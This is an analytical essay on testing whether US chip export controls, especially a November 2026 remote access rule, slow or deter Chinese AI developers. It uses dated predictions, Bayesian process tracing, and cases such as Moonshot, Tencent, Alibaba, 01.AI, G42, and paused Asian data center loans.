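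Several changes often happen at once. Within about a week in November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive resigned, Commerce issued the remote access rule, and Nvidia announced its results and the end of its licensed shipments to China. An event study of Nvidia's shares could not separate the effects of these events. A simple comparison of Chinese labs before and after that week could not separate them either, because some labs lost both imported and rented chips.

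Weak enforcement makes chips look less important than they are. Suppose a rule is meant to halve a lab's computing power, but smuggling and renting leave it with 80% of what it had. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert computing power into time, losing 20% puts the lab about one month further behind, while losing half would put it more than three months behind. An analyst who sees a one-month delay and assumes the rule worked as intended will conclude that computing power hardly matters. Analysts can avoid this mistake by measuring how much computing power the lab actually lost and comparing the delay with that loss.

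Chinese policy is the hardest problem for these tests, because only some of it is a response to the controls. Dates help a little in telling which policies are. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls, and that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no export controls. The second finding weakens the claim that controls drive Chinese progress, although Washington may have left those sectors uncontrolled because they were easier to master.

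### Predictions for the November 2026 rule

The remote access rule is a better test than most because Chinese labs differ in how much computing power they rent abroad. Rented capacity makes up 36% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. If the rule removed all of it and nothing replaced it, the earlier formula implies that China as a whole would fall about two months further behind, which would be hard to detect. But a lab that rented three-quarters of its computing power would fall almost seven months further behind, while a lab that rented none would not be directly affected. The analyst should therefore compare heavy renters with other labs, grouping them by how much they rented before November 2026.

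The 90-day grace period for data center owners ends on February 17, 2027. The table shows which results would indicate a real constraint and which would indicate none. The forecast for rented capacity, reported by ServerNews, predates the rule. The second-to-last row starts from Rhodium Group's figure of a sixfold American lead for 2027. Removing 36% of the Chinese total would raise that lead to about ninefold.

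| When to check | Measure | Real constraint | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2027 | Large contracts with Chinese customers in data centers abroad | Owners end or shrink them | They continue without licenses, or under new names |
| June 30, 2027 | Rent for advanced chips in Malaysia | Falls relative to rent in countries with few Chinese customers | Moves with rent elsewhere |
| September 30, 2027 | Time between a lab's major models | Grows more at labs that rented heavily | Changes equally at both kinds of lab |
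| December 31, 2027 | Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad | Below 1 million H100-equivalents | Close to the forecast of 2.8 million |
| December 31, 2027 | US computing power relative to that available to Chinese firms | Nine times or more | About six times |
| December 31, 2027 | Chinese companies training their first large model | Fewer among those that would have to rent chips | No difference between those that would have to rent and those that own chips |

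The price of renting chips in Malaysia should change first. It is also probably a more reliable sign than chip prices inside China, which could rise simply because Nvidia stopped shipping H200s. That halt should push Chinese companies toward renting and raise Malaysian rents, so a fall in those rents would be strong evidence that the rule was working.

Strong Chinese models in the spring of 2027 would not show that the rule had failed. Labs had a reason to finish large training runs before February 17, and the resulting models will appear in the following months. By September, most new models should come from runs that began under the rule, though some labs may still be using earlier work that they rushed to finish.

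Some results would fall in between. If rented capacity reached 2 million H100-equivalents, the rule would have slowed its growth without reversing it. If it reached 2.8 million because Commerce granted licenses, the rule would have changed who supplied Chinese labs but not how much capacity they got. This second result could well happen. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the Trump administration steers Chinese customers toward large American cloud companies, which it could watch more easily. Analysts should therefore count licensed and unlicensed rentals separately.

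The rules may change again before the test ends in December. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that in late November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten the controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. A new rule in the middle of 2027 would make the later rows much harder to interpret, so the checks in March and June matter most.

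Only the last row bears on companies deterred from starting, and it is the weakest statistically. Only a few Chinese companies train a first large model in any year, so a fall from four to two could easily be chance. The analyst would have to find out what the companies that didn't start had planned.

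## Looking for traces in plans, statements and dropped projects

A company that decides against a frontier program may leave evidence of the decision, even though it won't appear on a list of programs. Its budget may shrink, its managers may explain a change of plan to investors, or it may cancel an order for chips. A government may withdraw a tender for a computing center and reissue it for a smaller one. Lawsuits, bankruptcies and stock market listings sometimes make internal records public within a few years, while government archives usually take decades. Testing a causal claim about one case against such records is called process tracing.

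### How far a document should move an analyst

For each piece of evidence, the analyst asks how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if the claim were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a Chinese lab releases a model six months late, and an analyst starts with a 50% probability that chip controls caused the delay. The lab then publicly blames a chip shortage. The analyst estimates an 0.8 probability that the lab would say this if the controls were the cause, and 0.5 if they weren't, because a shortage is less embarrassing to admit than bad engineering. The statement is therefore 1.6 times as likely if the controls were the cause, which raises the analyst's probability from 50% to about 62%.

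Later, an internal record shows that the lab cut a training run just after a chip order was cancelled. The analyst puts the probability of finding such a record at 0.3 if the controls caused the delay and 0.03 if they didn't. The record is therefore 10 times as likely if the controls caused the delay, which raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the analyst's belief to 94%. Had the analyst chosen 0.1 instead of 0.03, belief would have risen only to 83%, so it's best to write these probabilities down before opening the files.

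The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls evidence like the internal record a "smoking gun". He contrasts it with a "hoop test", which a true claim should almost always pass. If the controls deterred a company from starting a program, its board papers should mention a plan for one. Suppose a thorough search has a 95% chance of finding such a plan if the controls deterred the company, and a 40% chance if they didn't. Finding a plan would then raise a 50% probability of deterrence only to 70%, but finding none would lower it from 50% to 8%.

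The analyst can multiply ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If five newspapers repeat the lab's excuse and the analyst counts it five times, the analyst's belief rises to 91% based on one statement. This is a real risk with the November 2026 news, much of which comes from a few reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*.

The internal record also does not show whether the controls deterred the lab or denied it the chips. That depends mostly on whether the lab or its supplier cancelled the order.

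### What Chinese developers said in November 2026

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is a forecast for an extreme case, and no delay has happened yet. Moonshot's earlier behavior looks like denial rather than deterrence. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July the company was planning a much larger model, Kimi K4, and seeking more Blackwell chips for it. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that by early November it was trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe.

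In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that Moonshot was also considering a $5 billion share listing in Hong Kong. A company about to sell shares has a reason to play down threats to its release schedule, so a warning from its managers would be fairly strong evidence. An anonymous warning is harder to weigh because the speaker might be a manager, an investor or someone who wants the rule relaxed.

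Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (trained numbers), in November. The chip rule can hardly explain why the model wasn't ready that month, because the rule took effect only on November 19. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, but thought the rule could push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. That release could reflect redirection toward smaller models, or it could be an ordinary update.

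Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on November 18 that the next version of Hunyuan, the company's main model, would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Lau had little reason to alarm shareholders without cause, but he could also use the rule as an excuse if the next model disappointed them.

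His statement is useful mainly because we can check it. The Chinese commentator 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, counted a major Hunyuan release about every two months since the spring, most recently Hy4 on November 4, and wrote that the market had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year. If Hy5 arrives in April, the analyst can compare that date with this earlier schedule. The schedule is based on only four releases, two of them previews, so a delay of a few weeks would mean little.

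Tencent's spending doesn't suggest that it has lowered its ambitions. Capital expenditure rose 527% from a year earlier to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter, and the company expects to keep it near that peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. But its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said Tencent was leaving some prepaid computing contracts because of the recent changes. These exits are the closest real counterpart to the cancelled order in the invented example, and they would be much stronger evidence if a record showed that Tencent had cut a training run as a result. It's unclear whether Tencent chose to leave or the data center owners could no longer legally serve it.

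Tencent's growing chip rental business is evidence against a severe shortage at the company before November. Tencent had begun assigning more of its computing power to outside customers, and its revenue from renting out AI chips grew by more than 30% in a single quarter, according to 卫夕指北. A company desperate for training chips would be unlikely to rent out more computing power, unless the chips it rented out were poorly suited to training.

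Alibaba gave the clearest public sign that a Chinese developer might build less. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032 and reduce capital spending somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He also suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%. In the latest quarter, revenue from AI and cloud together grew 53%. A chief executive would rather not admit these things, but the assessment was preliminary and the 20 gigawatts include ordinary cloud computing. Alibaba also plans to invest more in domestic chips, so part of the money from any cut would go there instead.

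Wu's claim that Alibaba's own chips can already train "ultra-large-scale" models deserves less weight. Alibaba plans to list its chip unit, T-Head, in Hong Kong, so he had reason to praise the chips whether or not they were good enough.

American rules may not be the only cause of a chip shortage. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report of November 5 that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so that shipment would have increased China's total computing power by about a fifth, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of that total. A lab could therefore truthfully blame a delay on a lack of chips even if Beijing had helped to cause the shortage.

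### Two companies that left the race

01.AI and Baichuan, two of China's best-funded AI startups, stopped trying to train their own frontier models. Their decisions could be evidence that the controls deter companies, but neither startup gave chip controls as its main reason.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023. That November he told Bloomberg that the company had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips for about 18 months. In January 2025 he told the Chinese outlet LatePost that only big technology companies could afford to keep training the largest models, and that 01.AI would stop pursuing them and concentrate on smaller models and applications. The company set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and within a few months it was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

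The stockpile shows that the controls influenced 01.AI's plans early on. But Lee estimated that the chips would last until about May 2025, and the company changed course before then. It may have been looking ahead to its next chip purchase, or it may have found the business unprofitable.

When a founder drops a program as "too expensive", the controls may have contributed to the expense. Suppose a program would cost 100 with freely traded chips and 150 under the controls. If it would bring in 120, the controls made it unprofitable, but if it would bring in 80, the founder would have dropped it anyway. The founder could truthfully blame the cost in both cases, so the analyst needs the budget to tell them apart. For 01.AI, free models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were also reducing what customers would pay for another model.

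Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, told staff in April 2025 that the company had spread itself too thin and would concentrate on medicine. A medical model it released that August used one of Alibaba's Qwen models as its base. A deterred developer might adapt someone else's model like this instead of training its own, but many companies with no trouble getting chips do it too.

Startups with unrestricted access to chips also gave up at about this time. Inflection, an American company that had planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Germany's Aleph Alpha moved away from competing on large language models later that year. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai faced the same controls as 01.AI and Baichuan but kept going, Z.ai even after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The controls were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient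 to make a startup quit. They may still have been decisive for 01.AI, but the public record gives an analyst little reason to revise their initial estimate by much.

### G42 and a condition it could meet

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the government, is a clearer case of US pressure changing a decision. In 2023 the US government began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under security terms that involved both governments, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

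Peng's statement alone would be weak evidence, since he wanted Washington to hear it. G42's replacement of equipment and sale of investments are stronger evidence because they cost more than giving an interview, and the order of events fits his explanation. G42 may also have wanted Microsoft's money, but getting it also depended on satisfying the American government.

US pressure made G42 cut its ties with China, but it didn't reduce the company's AI work, and complying gave G42 chips to do more. An analyst who counted G42 as a deterred frontier program would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. The case suggests that a company will change course when the US government asks for something specific, can check the result, and offers chips in return.

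### Sellers and lenders

The best evidence of deterrence in late 2026 concerns the companies that supply and finance data centers. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, November 26, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let them ship existing orders.

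Part of the halt was ordinary compliance, because many of these shipments now need a license. But the rule also covers Brazil, which the reported halt didn't include, so Nvidia may have been reacting to the risk that chips in Southeast Asia would end up serving China. It may also just have had few Brazilian orders. The rule exempts companies with American parents, so if Nvidia stopped supplying those too, it went further than the law required. Nvidia had other reasons to be cautious, since Congress was about to question its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the company had reinstated on November 23, and its board had set up a committee to oversee export compliance. Nobody outside the company knew whether the halt would last.

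Banks are a cleaner test because the rule's license requirements apply to the chip trade and data centers, not to banks. By November 18, two days after Commerce announced the rule and a day before it took effect, lenders had paused work on a loan for chips that would serve ByteDance, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026) describes that loan and three others. The last row of the table comes from Faisal's *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (2026).

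| Borrower | Loan | What lenders reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Postponed their checks on the borrower |
| Aolani | $480 million | Paused work and asked more questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank dropped out |
| A data center in Thailand | $300 million | One fund withdrew |
| Zankore, in Indonesia | $3.1 billion | Could not sell shares of the loan to other banks by the end of October |

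The first four loans total nearly $7.8 billion, about 16% of the $49 billion in data center loans that CFi.CN reports for the region. Bridge accounts for 85% of the $7.8 billion, and its lenders had only postponed their checks. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, no lender had reportedly cancelled any of the four deals by late November.

Zankore's loan shows why the rule shouldn't be blamed for every setback. The loan missed its target two weeks before the rule came out, even though Nvidia had promised to buy up to 100 megawatts of any capacity Zankore couldn't sell. Lending to the region's data centers had grown from almost nothing in two years, so some banks may have wanted to cut back anyway.

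A small chance that a borrower won't get a license can be enough to put off a bank. Suppose a loan would earn 3% over its life, but the bank sees a 10% chance that the borrower will fail to get a license, in which case the bank would lose 40% of its money. The expected loss is 4%, more than the loan would earn, so the bank refuses. Uncertainty about the rules can therefore stop projects that Commerce would have approved. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that some lenders now ask for proof of a license before they release money for chips. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that loans were still delayed in early December because banks thought some borrowers might not get licenses.

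Data center owners have begun to react too. Nanos and colleagues write that some with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, paused its plans for a US share listing. It's too early to say how much less anyone will build. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. The figures for 2027 will show whether the caution lasted.

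When fear of penalties keeps a bank or seller out of a deal, the Chinese lab is denied chips it still wants. ByteDance's ambitions did not shrink when its supplier's bankers became nervous. Before November, the threat of punishment had also failed to deter many sellers and brokers, if Nanos and colleagues are even roughly right that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China despite years of controls.

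### Who gains from each answer

Nearly everyone who talks about the controls gains from a particular answer. The analyst should account for this in the likelihood ratio instead of dismissing what they say. If a speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the ratio is close to 1. The ratio is usually higher for a statement that hurts the speaker.

| Speaker | Answer that helps the speaker | What would be more informative |
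|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab courting investors | It can manage with domestic chips | A warning to investors of a specific delay |
| Chinese lab with a late or weak model | Chips were to blame | An admission that chips were not the problem |
| Nvidia | Controls fail and help Huawei | Internal forecasts in which Chinese buyers can't replace its chips |
| US AI companies that favor controls | Controls work, and tighter ones would work better | Their own tests showing that a rival lost chips without falling behind |
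| US officials | Their rule works, or evasion is so common that they need more powers | An internal review that finds no effect |
| Chinese officials and state media | China is coping | An admission that the gap will last |

The last row has a real example. In an article by Tao in the state-run *Global Times*, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". State media seldom volunteer such a view, so it is stronger evidence than the praise of domestic chips around it. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's protest against the November rule is weak evidence, because the ministry would probably have objected to a harmless rule too. Research firms also have interests. SemiAnalysis, which published the 1.5-gigawatt figure, sells detailed data on the chip trade, and those data are more valuable if a large flow of chips is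 hidden.

### Silence and evidence against deterrence

A company's silence is usually weak evidence that it wasn't deterred, because deterred companies rarely have a reason to speak. In the invented example, suppose the analyst searches all the lab's files and finds no record of a cut training run. The analyst's belief that the controls caused the delay falls from 62% to 54%, because even if they did, the search had only a 30% chance of finding such a record. If the analyst had only a one in ten chance of seeing the right file, the belief falls only to 61%.

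Silence about chips is stronger evidence when someone had a reason to mention them. If the lab in the example explains its delay without mentioning chips, the ratio is 0.2:0.5, and a 50% probability falls to 29%. Similarly, if Tencent released Hy5 months late and its managers talked only about engineering when analysts asked why, their silence about chips would be informative.

Some records would be direct evidence against deterrence. They might show that a company dropped its plan before the controls began in October 2022, left chips idle while it cut back on training, or turned down computing power that it could have bought legally at an ordinary price. Board papers might show that the directors worried about staff or customers and never discussed chips. If a program went ahead on its original date and at its planned size, the controls had no effect on that decision, whatever the managers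 said in public.

For 01.AI, the most useful record would show what happened to its chip stockpile. If the company sold or rented out good training chips after January 2025, a shortage probably didn't drive its decision. A quote for new chips that it couldn't afford would suggest that a shortage did. These records may never become public, because private companies have no duty to open their archives. Historians still lack many of the records that would explain why even South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programs. Moonshot's stock market listing, if it goes ahead, could provide evidence sooner. Its prospectus will probably contain a standard warning about export controls, but lawyers would include that in any case. The amount of computing power the company had under contract before and after November 2026 would be more useful evidence.
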